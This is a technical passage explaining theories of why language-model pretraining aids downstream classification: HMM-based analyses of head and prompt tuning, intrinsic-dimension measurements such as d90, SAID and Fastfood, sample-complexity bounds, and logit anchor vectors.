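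Non-degeneracy is a condition for recovering every possible label, but a particular label may need less. Moving probability in equal amounts from praise and complaint into the mixed state changes neither the word probabilities nor the difference between praise and complaint, so a site that only compares praise with complaint can still use the weights 2, 0 and −2. A stricter site that calls a review favourable only if praise is at least three times as probable as complaint, so that μ = (1, −3, 0), cannot always determine its label from the word probabilities. For example, the word probabilities (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) fit both the posterior (0.7, 0.3, 0), which fails this test, and the posterior (0.4, 0, 0.6), which passes it.

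The condition also limits the number of states. Each column of W has one entry per word, so the number of linearly independent columns can't exceed the number of words. An HMM with more states than words is therefore always degenerate. This can happen even with a large vocabulary, because the state has to include everything that influences later words. If it combines 50 grammatical roles with 300 topics and 3 attitudes, there are already 45,000 states, more than BERT's 30,000 tokens.

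Even when the columns are independent, they can be so close to dependent that the theorem is of little practical use. If praise emits (0.354, 0.3, 0.346) and complaint emits (0.346, 0.3, 0.354), the left inverse exists, but the classifier that computes π(praise) − π(complaint) needs weights of +125 and −125. A model that overestimates "lovely" by 0.004 and underestimates "dull" by 0.004 then shifts the score by a whole point, enough to make an evenly balanced review look certain to be praise. Theorem 3.3 assumes that the pretrained model outputs exactly the true probabilities, so this problem does not arise. Real models make errors, and how much those errors matter depends on how far W is from degenerate, which the theorem does not measure.

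### Removing irrelevant states with a prompt

Prompt tuning can work where head tuning cannot, because a trained prompt can rule out some states before the model makes its prediction. For the strict site, head tuning fails only because of the mixed state, to which μ gives no weight. If a prompt placed before the blank ruled out the mixed state there, the word probabilities would depend only on praise and complaint, whose columns are independent. The classifier could then recover the relative probabilities of praise and complaint, which are all the label depends on.

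Wei and colleagues show how a prompt can do this. In exact inference on an HMM, an observed word matters only through its row of W, which lists the probability of each state emitting it. With the mixed state included, "lovely" enters the calculation as (0.6, 0.1, 0.35). A trained prompt vector can be any list of numbers between 0 and 1, including one that matches no real word's row. The vector (1, 0, 0) acts as an invented word that only the praise state emits, so the state at the prompt's position must be praise, and the state at the blank must be one that praise can move to.

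Theorem 3.6 requires a set of essential states with three properties. The set must include every state to which μ gives weight, and the columns of W for its states must be linearly independent. It must also consist of exactly the states that the chain can reach in one step from some set of starting states. This reachability condition is needed because the prompt acts on the state before the blank, not on the blank itself. In the example, a prompt can exclude the mixed state if the chain never moves directly to it from praise, even if it does from complaint. If the chain can move to the mixed state from praise, complaint and the mixed state itself, no prompt of this kind can exclude it.

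Theorem 3.3, which covers head tuning, requires only that the network's outputs be right, however it computes them. The prompt-tuning theorem also requires the network to respond correctly to vectors that never occurred in training, and Wei and colleagues assume that it does so by carrying out exact HMM inference on whatever vectors it receives. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In its experiments, a very small transformer (the type of network that BERT and GPT-2 are) was trained on text from one HMM with three states and three words. The transformer's predictions came very close to those of a fixed linear function of the last eight words, which never computes a posterior. Such a network can predict words almost perfectly, as Theorem 3.3 requires, and still respond to an artificial prompt vector quite differently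 from exact inference.

### Lasting meaning and changing syntax

A plain HMM is a poor fit for a label like sentiment, which describes the whole review. In the two-state example, the dependence between the states at two positions is multiplied by 0.84 for each word between them, so less than a thousandth of it remains after 50 words. Since the label depends on the first state, words near the end of the review provide hardly any evidence about the label.

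Wei and colleagues therefore add a memory that stays fixed throughout the text. It has several cells, each holding one value from a finite set. The hidden state at each position now consists of a syntactic state, such as "noun" or "article", and an index that picks one of the cells. The probability of a word depends only on the syntactic state, the index and the value in the chosen cell.

The paper's example is the sentence "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily." One cell could hold the subject (cow), another the location (pasture) and another the sentiment (happily). The index points to the subject cell at "cow" and "rolled", and to the location cell at "pasture" and "grass". The syntactic state changes with each word, but the cells do not. A downstream label is a linear function of the posterior of one cell. In sentiment analysis, that is the sentiment cell, and the cow's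 location does not matter.

This model is still formally an HMM if each combination of memory contents, index and syntactic state counts as a single state whose memory part never changes. Theorem 3.3 could apply to it, but the model would have too many states for any vocabulary to satisfy non-degeneracy. Three memory cells with 100 possible values each give a million possible memories, before counting syntax.

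The condition would also fail for a more basic reason. When the syntactic state is "article", the next word is "a", "an" or "the", whatever the memory contains, so the columns of W for an article in a happy text and an article in a sad one are nearly identical.

Theorem 4.3 replaces non-degeneracy with a condition on only some of the states, called the recoverable states, which all point to the cell that the label depends on. For these states, the word distributions for the different values of the cell must be linearly independent. This might hold for a state that produces nouns and points to the location cell, since a pasture, a kitchen and a harbour lead to different nouns. No nonzero linear combination of these distributions may equal a linear combination of distributions from the other states. Articles can be uninformative because the classifier will not use them.

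A linear head on a single output cannot find the informative positions, so the theorem uses an attention head, which scores each position and reads from those with the highest scores. Its input at each position i is the model's prediction for word i given all the other words, and it gives the highest scores to positions where those other words make it certain that the state is recoverable. For example, in "The cow in the ___ rolled on the grass happily", the blank almost has to be a noun of place.

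At such a position, the head first applies a left inverse to the predicted probabilities to get the joint posterior of the cell's value and the syntactic state given the other words. It then multiplies each entry by the probability that its combination of value and state would emit the word that actually appears, "pasture". By Bayes' rule, the result is proportional to the posterior given the whole sentence, and the last step is a linear function of that result. The theorem covers every text with at least one suitable position. It requires certainty about the syntactic state there, but Wei and colleagues consider this realistic because the rest of a sentence usually determines a word's syntactic role.

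Prompt tuning weakens the condition further. Theorem 4.6, which covers a memory with a single cell, requires independence only for the cell values that have nonzero weight in μ, because the prompt can rule out the others. The theorem assumes that the chain starts in its long-run distribution. It needs no reachability condition on A, because the memory never changes and so cannot return to a value that the prompt has excluded.

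### The simulations

Wei and colleagues tested the theorems with networks that only approximate the true probabilities. They generated HMMs with random transition, emission and starting probabilities and a vocabulary of 10 words, then pretrained a BERT-like masked-word model on the resulting text. The downstream texts had 129 positions, with a blank in the first. They calculated the exact posterior π of the hidden state at the blank and labelled each text by the sign of μ·π, where μ was non-zero for six randomly chosen states.

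Head tuning trained a linear classifier on the model's probabilities for the blank, and prompt tuning also trained 20 input vectors placed before the text. Averaged over 20 trials, prompt tuning was clearly more accurate at every number of hidden states tested, from 4 to 30, and its advantage was greatest when the states outnumbered the 10 words, as the theory predicts.

The theorems do not fully explain this result. Prompt tuning also helped with 4 and 8 states, where random emission probabilities almost certainly satisfy non-degeneracy and a linear head is therefore enough by Theorem 3.3. The most likely reason is that the trained model's probabilities are slightly wrong and some columns of W are nearly linearly dependent, so the left inverse magnifies the errors. The reachability condition is also hard to meet in a random HMM. If the transition matrix has no zeros, every state can reach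 every other in one step, and no prompt can completely exclude any state. A prompt could still make irrelevant states less probable, which may be how prompt tuning helped.

In the other comparison, the text came from HMMs that combined four hidden states with a memory cell holding one of 2, 3, 5 or 7 possible values, for a total of 8 to 28 states. An attention head on the frozen model's outputs recovered the label with nearly 100% accuracy at every size, well above the accuracy of a linear head on text from plain HMMs with similar numbers of states. These figures are averages over only 5 trials.

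The comparison changes the text, the classifier and the label together, so it does not show which of them made the difference. Theorem 4.3 can explain only part of the result. A vocabulary of 10 words allows at most 10 linearly independent distributions, but combining four states with 3 or more memory values gives at least 12. Barring a coincidence in the random emission probabilities, the theorem's condition could hold only for the memory with 2 values. A simpler explanation for the high accuracy is that all 128 visible words carry evidence about the same unchanging value, so its posterior is usually close to certain and small errors do no harm. In the plain HMM, only the first few words after the blank carry much evidence about the state at the blank.

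### What the outputs leave out

Theorems 3.3 and 4.3 use only the model's word probabilities. Other researchers have trained transformers on text from known HMMs and examined their activations, the numbers computed inside the network, to see whether the posterior can be found there too.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next word in sequences generated by an HMM with three states and three words. After training, a linear function of the 64 activations in the network's final layer closely matched the posterior over the HMM's states. The match appeared gradually during training and held for inputs not used to fit the function.

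Non-degeneracy fails in their other example. The text consists of zeros and ones in groups of three, where the first two digits are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. There are five hidden states but only two words, and every state that precedes a random digit gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The network's final layer did not contain the posterior, but the activations of all its layers combined did. Distances between the network's representations of different posteriors closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and only weakly matched the distances between next-word probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network has to keep track of its position in the group to predict later digits, but it can drop that information just before the output when it doesn't affect the prediction of the next digit.

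So a classifier on the word probabilities can fail to predict a label even when the network's earlier layers contain the information it needs. Full fine-tuning can carry that information through to the output, which may be one reason it does better than head tuning, but Wei and colleagues prove nothing about full fine-tuning.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) extends the finding to more realistic text. It describes a model trained on English-like text whose style or content depended on a planted hidden variable with eight states. A linear function of the model's activations gave a somewhat noisy version of the posterior that an ideal observer would compute, while a control model without that training did much worse.

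### How many labels the classifier needs

Like Saunshi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues prove that a good classifier or prompt exists but give no guarantee about how many labelled reviews the film site needs to find it.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a general class of hidden-variable models. They assume that a hidden variable z connects a text x to its label y, and that x and y are independent once z is known. Pretraining picks, from a class Φ of models of x and z, the one that gives m unlabelled texts the highest probability. (For a next-word model, this amounts to minimising cross-entropy.) The site then freezes that model and picks, from a class Ψ of possible relations between z and y, the one with the lowest loss on n labelled texts. With high probability, and leaving out constants and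 logarithms, the resulting loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

κ√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n).

C_Φ and C_Ψ measure the richness of the two classes, and κ is a constant that depends on the problem. A site that trained on its labelled texts alone would have to choose from both classes at once, with a bound of √(C_Φ∘Ψ/n), where C_Φ∘Ψ measures the richness of the combined class. Pretraining uses the unlabelled texts for the harder part of the learning, so the labelled texts are needed only to learn the relation between z and y.

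Suppose each text is a point in d dimensions, scattered around the centre of one of K clusters, and its label depends on the cluster. If the centres are far enough apart, the error bound is √(dK/n) with n labelled texts alone, and √(dK/m) + √(K/n) after pretraining on m unlabelled texts. For d = 768, K = 10 and 1,000 labelled texts, the bound without pretraining is about 2.8, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Pretraining on 100 million unlabelled texts lowers it to about 0.11. With enough unlabelled texts, the number of labels needed grows with the number of clusters and hardly depends on the dimension.

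This works only if the unlabelled texts reveal something about the hidden variable. Ge and colleagues give a case where they do not. Suppose the texts x follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the hidden variable is z = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The distribution of the texts is the same for every A, so no number of unlabelled texts reveals anything about A. The same problem arises when reviews are labelled by whether they have an even number of letters.

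Their informativeness condition rules out such cases by requiring that any model in Φ that is close to the truth about x alone is also close to the truth about x and z together, with an error at most κ times as large. The model's labels for the hidden values may differ from the true ones, for example with clusters 3 and 7 swapped, because the second stage of training can adjust to that. When κ is large, a model can have a small error about the texts but a large one about the hidden variable. Nearly dependent columns of W cause the same difficulty in an HMM.

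In the published version, Ge and colleagues treat the usual method of training a linear head on a pretrained network as a special case. If the label is a linear function of z plus noise, the best prediction applies the same function to the average of z given the text, and that average corresponds to the network's features. If z is a vector with a 1 for the text's hidden state and 0 for the others, the average is exactly the posterior π. The head then has one weight per hidden state, and the bound suggests that the number of labels needed should grow with the number of states. A plain HMM with 45,000 states would therefore need far more labels than a sentiment cell with three values.

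The guarantee does not transfer directly to language models. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same distribution, so it is a better description of a site that pretrains on unlabelled film reviews than of one that starts from a model of the whole web. The factor γ of Saunshi and colleagues, despite its faults, does allow for that difference. The size of C_Φ is also a problem because, for neural networks, such measures of richness usually grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. BERT's corpus of 3.3 billion words amounts to 33 million texts of 100 words each. If C_Φ is 100 million, the first term of the guarantee is already about 1.7 before κ enlarges it.

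Ge and colleagues work out the cases of clusters of the kind above, linear factor models and a method that learns from pairs of similar items, but not HMMs. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) come closest to filling this gap in *Masked prediction tasks*. They ask whether a perfect predictor determines A and W, up to the naming of the states, and they too assume that the states' word distributions are linearly independent. Predicting one word from one other word is not enough, because the predictor depends on A and W only through a product of matrices that can be factored in more than one way, so two different HMMs can give identical predictions. Adding the reverse prediction and predictions two words apart is still not enough. Predicting two words jointly from a third does determine both matrices.

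Informativeness in an HMM may therefore depend on the prediction task as well as the text. But Liu and colleagues consider only perfect predictors and make no claims about finite samples, so their result does not give a value of κ. Without that value, we cannot use Ge and colleagues' bound to calculate a number of labels for an HMM.

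## The low-dimension account

The sentence-completion and hidden-variable accounts describe what a classifier can read from a model's word probabilities. Aghajanyan and colleagues asked instead how many numbers training must set to turn a pretrained model into a good classifier. Training might have to adjust all 125 million weights of RoBERTa-base in a coordinated way, or a few hundred independent adjustments might be enough. Their counting method comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to networks trained from scratch, mostly on images and simple control problems.

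### Conditions and parameters

Li and colleagues introduce intrinsic dimension with a problem that is easy to solve by hand. A vector has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, up to 10 for the last hundred. These are only ten conditions, so one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions without breaking any of them. The intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions, here 1,000 − 990 = 10.

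Searching along random directions gives the same answer. Suppose we start from a random vector and can move only along d random directions. The ten conditions then become ten linear equations in d unknowns, the distances to move along each direction. A solution almost surely exists when d is ten, but almost surely does not when d is nine, because there are then more equations than unknowns.

The blind search works even though nobody can write down the conditions that a neural network's weights must meet to recognise paraphrases. Researchers increase d until training succeeds. The value of d at which it first succeeds depends on the shape of the region of good weights as seen from the starting point. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for predicting this value.

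### Measuring d90

Let θ₀ be the list of all D pretrained weights. The method writes the adapted weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns. The researcher first fine-tunes the whole model in the usual way and records its score on held-out examples. Next come the restricted runs. The researcher freezes θ₀, draws P once and never changes it, and sets z to zero, so that training begins exactly at the pretrained model. At each step, the computer works out the gradient for all D weights and multiplies it by the transpose of P, which gives the gradient for z. Only z changes. After repeating this for many values of d, the researcher reports the smallest d that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. This is d90. If full fine-tuning gets 85% right, the standard is 76.5%.

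The new classification layer also goes through the projection, so d is the total number of parameters trained for the task. The procedure doesn't save any computation, because each step requires computing the full gradient and then applying the projection.

Li and colleagues chose 90% because the number of dimensions needed to match full training exactly changed a great deal with tiny changes in accuracy, and could come close to D when the fully trained network was very well tuned. This choice affects how to read the results. On MRPC, where the task is to say whether two sentences mean the same, always answering "yes" is right about 68% of the time. Hu and colleagues list 90.9% for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, which would put the 90% threshold at 81.8%, about three-fifths of the way from always answering "yes" to the fully fine-tuned score.

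### Fastfood

For large models, the obvious way to do the projection is impossible. RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, so with d = 1,000 a dense P has 355 billion entries and takes up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies z by a matrix that behaves much like a dense random one but never has to be stored. It factors the matrix as

M = HGΠHB.

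The matrices act from right to left. B flips the sign of each entry of z at random. H, a Hadamard matrix made up of +1s and −1s, then mixes every entry with every other. The 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and larger ones repeat that operation on halves of the list. Π shuffles the result, G multiplies each entry by its own random Gaussian number, and H mixes the entries again.

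If d is 1,000, the procedure pads z with zeros to 1,024 entries, the next power of two. Multiplying by H then takes about 10,000 additions and subtractions instead of about a million. Each copy of M produces 1,024 numbers, so RoBERTa-Large needs about 347,000 independently drawn copies to cover all its weights. A single random seed can regenerate all of them. Li and colleagues tested the projection on 60 million weights, with d set to 1% of that number. One forward and backward pass through the projection took 0.8 seconds with Fastfood, and they estimated that a dense matrix would take 4,400 seconds.

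### Scaling each layer

The plain method, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call Direct Intrinsic Dimension (DID), treats the weights as one long list. But the layers of a language model specialise, and a task may need large changes in some layers and hardly any in others. Their second method, Structure-Aware Intrinsic Dimension (SAID), gives each layer i a trainable scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ.

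With m layers, SAID uses m of its d numbers as scales, one per layer, and the other d − m for z. *Compacter* (Karimi Mahabadi, Henderson and Ruder, 2021), which uses SAID as a baseline, instead describes one scale per weight matrix.

SAID can scale a layer's changes with one number, whereas DID can do so only if some combination of its random directions happens to have that effect. The weights SAID can reach no longer form a flat subspace, because the method multiplies trained numbers by one another. One of the d numbers is also redundant, since doubling every scale and halving z leaves the weights unchanged.

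### The 2020 measurements

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured four models on two tasks. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs. QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, has about 363,000. For each model and task, they ran 100 restricted trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates for each. The table gives d90.

| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, SAID | QQP, DID |
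|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The lowest figure, 207, is less than one millionth of the number of weights in RoBERTa-Large. Even the highest is under 0.01% of the weights in BERT-Base. Networks trained from scratch on much simpler material can have a higher d90. Li and colleagues found a d90 of 750 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits and 9,000 for one that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 500,000 numbers out of 1.2 million were not enough.

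QQP has about a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, but d90 does not grow in proportion. With SAID it is 896 on both tasks for RoBERTa-Base, and for BERT-Large it rises only from 1,037 on MRPC to 1,200 on QQP. This fits the idea that d90 measures how difficult the rule connecting texts to labels is, which does not depend on the number of examples. The other two models fit this idea less well, because their d90 with SAID is nearly four times as high on QQP as on MRPC for RoBERTa-Large and five times as high for BERT-Base. d90 is lower with SAID than with DID in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the eighth, although some of the gaps are small. If the 100 values of d were evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, neighbouring values differed by about 7%, so 896 and 1,000 are less than two steps apart.

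### Why the figures are upper bounds

A random subspace is chosen without regard to the task, so most of its directions are of little use, and a well-chosen subspace would need fewer. Training can also miss good weights that the subspace contains, and Fastfood limits which subspaces can be tried. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore describe their figures as crude and expect the true intrinsic dimension to be much lower.

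If any subspace were allowed, the question would be trivial, because the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fully fine-tuned ones has one dimension and contains an excellent solution. But finding that line requires solving the task first, and specifying its direction takes 355 million numbers. The random projection avoids this problem because the researcher chooses it before seeing any labels.

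Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, measured how much the choice of directions matters. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of eight tasks, saved the weights at intervals, and extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved. Then they returned to the pretrained model and trained only 32 numbers per layer along those directions (64 for the largest task). The average score was 84.4, against 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 for random subspaces of the same size. Finding the directions had already used all the labels, so these 32 numbers don't describe everything the model learned about the task.

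A second experiment removes most of that objection. For each task, Zhang and colleagues built a seven-dimensional subspace using directions only from the other seven tasks. On MRPC the model reached 80.4% in this subspace but 68.4% in a random eight-dimensional one, which is no better than always answering "yes". So some directions are useful for several tasks, and a random projection mostly misses them. These dimension counts are not comparable with d90, because in all these runs the word-embedding and classification layers trained without restriction.

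### Pretraining and model size

If pretraining makes d90 small, d90 should fall as pretraining continues. To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps instead of the usual 500,000, with half the usual batch size. Every 10,000 steps they saved the model and measured d90 with SAID on six tasks: MRPC, QQP, two sentiment tasks (SST-2 and Yelp Polarity), and two tasks of judging whether one text follows from another (MNLI and ANLI). They searched values of d from 100 to 4 million.

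On all six tasks, d90 fell throughout pretraining. Each saved model had to reach 90% of its own score after full fine-tuning, and that score tended to rise as pretraining continued, so later models generally met a higher standard with fewer trained parameters. The tasks' d90 values were also in a sensible order. Yelp reviews, which are easy to classify, had a lower d90 at every stage than ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models.

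The evidence is limited to one training run of one architecture. The curves for some tasks begin late, because the earliest models did no better than always choosing the most common label, or because training with SAID was unstable. A 90% standard is also weaker for a hard task than for an easy one. On a task with three equally common labels, if a model scores 45% after full fine-tuning, the standard is 40.5%, about seven points above guessing.

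To test the effect of model size, Aghajanyan and colleagues used SAID to measure d90 on MRPC for eighteen existing models, from small ones to the three-billion-parameter version of T5. The larger models generally had a lower d90, and the pattern held on other datasets. If every extra weight were one more thing to learn, d90 would have risen with size. In Li and colleagues' digit-recognising networks, which were not pretrained, d90 changed by a factor of only 1.33 when size varied by a factor of 24, because the extra weights mainly added more ways to solve the same problem.

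The eighteen models also differ in their training texts, the amount of text and the prediction task. A proper test of the effect of size would train models of many sizes with the same recipe, but Aghajanyan and colleagues say they could not afford it. The recipe can make a large difference. In the table, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base are similar in size, but their d90 values on QQP are 8,030 and 896. The trend with size can also depend on the method of measurement. With DID on MRPC, BERT-Large needs more numbers than BERT-Base, 2,493 against 1,861.

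### Tasks as short descriptions

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d90 as the length of a task's description. Suppose the film site wants to send a partner a paraphrase classifier based on RoBERTa-Large. After full fine-tuning, it would have to send 355 million weights, about 1.4 gigabytes. If the partner already has the pretrained model, the site can train with SAID and send only 207 numbers and the random seed for the projection, less than a kilobyte. The partner uses the seed to regenerate P and then computes the same weights. On this reading, pretraining builds a framework in which language tasks have short descriptions, and the fall in d90 means the descriptions get shorter as pretraining continues.

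Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the measurement using the old principle that, when two models fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is likely to do better on new data. They use this principle to derive a generalisation bound that depends on d and not on the number of weights.

Each number usually takes 32 bits, however, so 774 numbers hold about 25,000 bits. That is far fewer than the 363,000 yes-or-no labels in QQP, so the description must capture something the examples have in common. For MRPC, the bit count does not rule out memorisation, because 207 numbers hold 6,624 bits and writing out every label takes only 3,700. But the 207 numbers are almost certainly not a list of answers, since d90 depends on held-out examples, where memorised answers do not help. Memorising also seems to take many more numbers in practice. When Li and colleagues gave 5,000 images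 random labels, their network needed 90,000 trainable numbers to learn them, or 18 per image.

The description is also short only if one already has the pretrained weights, because d90 does not include the information needed to specify them. A model whose corpus happened to include MRPC with its answers might need almost no further training, and its d90 would be tiny because it had already seen the answers. So a low d90 shows that the weights already hold most of what the task requires, but not how they acquired it.

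### Weights and outputs

In the low-dimension account, a task is easy if a small set of adjustments to the weights, spread through the whole network, turns the pretrained model into a good classifier. Unlike the first two accounts, it doesn't require the label to be a simple function of the word probabilities, or even that the original outputs revealed the label. It also assumes nothing about how people produce text. However, it offers no way to tell which tasks will be easy without measuring them.

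A task can require few adjustments to a model and still be hard to solve from its frozen features. When Zhang and colleagues froze all the transformer layers of RoBERTa-base and trained only the word embeddings and the classification layer, the model scored 68.4% on MRPC, again no better than always answering "yes". According to Aghajanyan and colleagues, training 896 numbers, projected at random across the same model's parameters, is enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. A linear classifier with two outputs on the model's 768 features has more than 1,500 parameters. A different training recipe might get more out of the frozen layers, but the comparison suggests that success depends on where the adjustments are made. The frozen model's last layer may not hold the information about paraphrase in a usable form, while small changes to earlier layers can make it usable.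 The networks studied by Shai and colleagues show how this could happen, since their earlier layers held information that the final layer had dropped.

### Another quantity with the same name

Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of a model's representations. When a network processes a corpus, it computes a vector for each word in context. These vectors are points in a space with, say, 768 dimensions, but they may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

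*Less is More* (2025) estimates the dimension of such clouds in language models with a method called TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a cloud with k dimensions, half of the points have a ratio of second to first distance above 2^(1/k). This value is 1.41 for a flat sheet (k = 2) and 1.07 for ten dimensions, so the observed ratios give an estimate of k. Work cited in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) used this kind of estimate and found that word embeddings have a dimension of around 10.

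The dimension of a cloud depends on the texts and the model but not on any labels, whereas the d90 of a task depends on the labels and on the 90% standard. If the film site labels the same reviews once by sentiment and once by whether they contain an even number of letters, the cloud from the pretrained model is the same in both cases, but the d90 values would be very different, if the second task had one at all. A cloud of 768-number vectors also cannot have more than 768 dimensions, whereas BERT-Base has a d90 of 8,030 on QQP. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both can fall during training. *Less is More* reports that further training of RoBERTa-base on a set of dialogues lowered the dimension of its cloud for those dialogues and hardly changed it for Wikipedia or Reddit text. That result describes how the model arranges texts and doesn't show how many numbers are needed to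 learn a task.

### From random directions to LoRA

Hu and colleagues cite both papers as the inspiration for LoRA. They reasoned that if a few degrees of freedom are enough to adapt a model, the change in each weight matrix might also have a low rank.

A low intrinsic dimension does not imply that low-rank changes are enough. A random projection spreads each trained number over every entry of every matrix, so the change to a matrix normally has full rank, even if d is 1. A rank-1 LoRA correction to a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has 2,048 trained numbers, and training chooses the direction of the change as well as its size. LoRA therefore rests on a separate hypothesis, which has its own evidence. On MRPC, LoRA matched the 90.9% score of a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large by training 0.8 million numbers, thousands of times more than the 207 that were enough to reach 90% of the full score.

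Random projections are still used mainly for measurement. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that they use a lot of memory and are slow to train. Even for measuring newer models, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) counted LoRA parameters instead, because random projections are hard to optimise at that size. Other work has gone further with the idea of adapting a model using very few parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, training it on school mathematics problems.

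## Does predicting words well guarantee useful features?

The sentence-completion and hidden-variable accounts both imply that a model with better word predictions will be more useful for other tasks, but their main theorems concern classifiers on word probabilities, not on the features that people usually reuse. Wu and colleagues studied the logits, which come between the features and the probabilities. They assume that the true probabilities also come from a softmax, and that the downstream label is a simple function of the true logits. They prove that, even when a model's excess loss ε is small, a similar function of the model's own logits can fail to give the label in two ways.

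### Errors on rare words

In the emoticon example, the true probabilities after a favourable review are 0.0004 for ":)" and 0.0001 for ":(". If these figures swap after unfavourable reviews, the logit of ":)" minus the logit of ":(" is +1.39 after favourable reviews and −1.39 after unfavourable ones, so the film site can classify every review correctly by the sign of the difference. Suppose a model's logits are all correct except that the logit of ":)" is always 2 too low. The difference after a favourable review is then −0.61, so the classifier gets every favourable review wrong, but the KL divergence on those reviews is only 0.00045 nats.

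Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. If a word's true probability p is at most ½, a model's logit for it can be too low by any amount s, and this adds at most 2sp to the KL divergence. The downstream score changes by s times the word's weight. KL divergence weights the error in each word's log probability by the word's true probability, so for a rare enough word, an error that flips the label adds almost nothing to the divergence.

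The site could repair this model by adding 2 to every score, but other errors that add little to the loss can't be repaired. A model that gives both emoticons a probability of 0.00025 after every review has a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats on those texts, and its two logits contain no information about sentiment. The excess loss of the smallest GPT-2 model is more than a thousand times this divergence.

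This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, the guarantee for natural tasks, because that theorem concerns classifiers on probabilities with weights no larger than B. The model with equal emoticons is off by only 0.00015 on each probability, which hardly matters if the weights are small. But the site's task needs a B of about 3,300. With ε = 0.0001, the bound on the classification loss is then about 47 even if γ is 1, which is too loose to be useful to the site.

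Wu and colleagues regard such tasks as unnatural, since a label should not depend on whether a word has probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰. They therefore turn to classifiers that ignore any logit below a threshold. The score is a sum over a few relevant words,

Σ a(w) · max(0, z(w) − b(w)),

where z(w) is the word's logit, b(w) its threshold and a(w) its weight. An error that makes a low logit lower still then has no effect.

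### A shift that leaves every probability unchanged

With thresholds, the same word probabilities can give different scores. Suppose "great" has a logit of 2 after some review, "terrible" has 0 and "the" has 3. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. If the weights are +1 for "great" and −1 for "terrible", with both thresholds at 1, the score is 1 − 0 = 1, so the review counts as favourable. Subtracting 10 from all three logits shrinks every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, but the logits for "great" and "terrible" are now both below their thresholds and the score is 0.

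Theorem 2 shows that this can happen for any classifier of this form if the true logits are bounded. There is always a model that has exactly the true probabilities, and so zero excess loss, but on which the score is 0 for every text. The site could lower its thresholds to match a shift that was the same for all texts, but the loss does not determine the shift, so it could be 0 for the labelled reviews and −10 for later ones. A network can produce such shifts if all its word vectors share a component, because its features can then move along that component without changing any probability.

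Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the difference between two logits or the predicted probabilities, so classifiers that use either are unaffected. The shift can cause errors when a classifier compares a single logit with a fixed threshold.

### Anchor vectors

A shift does no harm if the classifier compares each logit with something that shifts by the same amount. The logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Z, does so, but it is not in general a linear function of the features. Wu and colleagues found that a close relative of log Z is almost linear. They leave the few most probable words out of the denominator and call the sum over the remaining words Z_bulk. Their hypothesis is that a single vector v₀, the anchor vector, satisfies

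f(s)·v₀ ≈ log Z_bulk(s)

for every text s. In the example, let the bulk consist of "the", the one word irrelevant to sentiment, so that log Z_bulk is 3. The logit of "great" is 1 below it. After the shift the two values are −8 and −7, and the difference is still 1.

Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on several GPT-2 models and on OPT, a family of openly available language models, using about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each model they found the best v₀ by least squares. The target values were around 10 and varied from text to text by a comparable amount, while the mean squared error was usually several orders of magnitude smaller. The fit improved as they left out more of the top words, and it was weaker for GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M. Earlier theory had predicted a nearly constant Z for word vectors spread evenly over a sphere, but in these models the vectors are not evenly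 spread and Z varies greatly. They do not know why anchor vectors exist.

With an anchor vector, the classifier can use f(s)·(φ(w) − v₀) in place of the logit, and low loss again implies good classification. Theorem 3 states that the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong is at most

288 ε / (γ · p_b² · Γ²).

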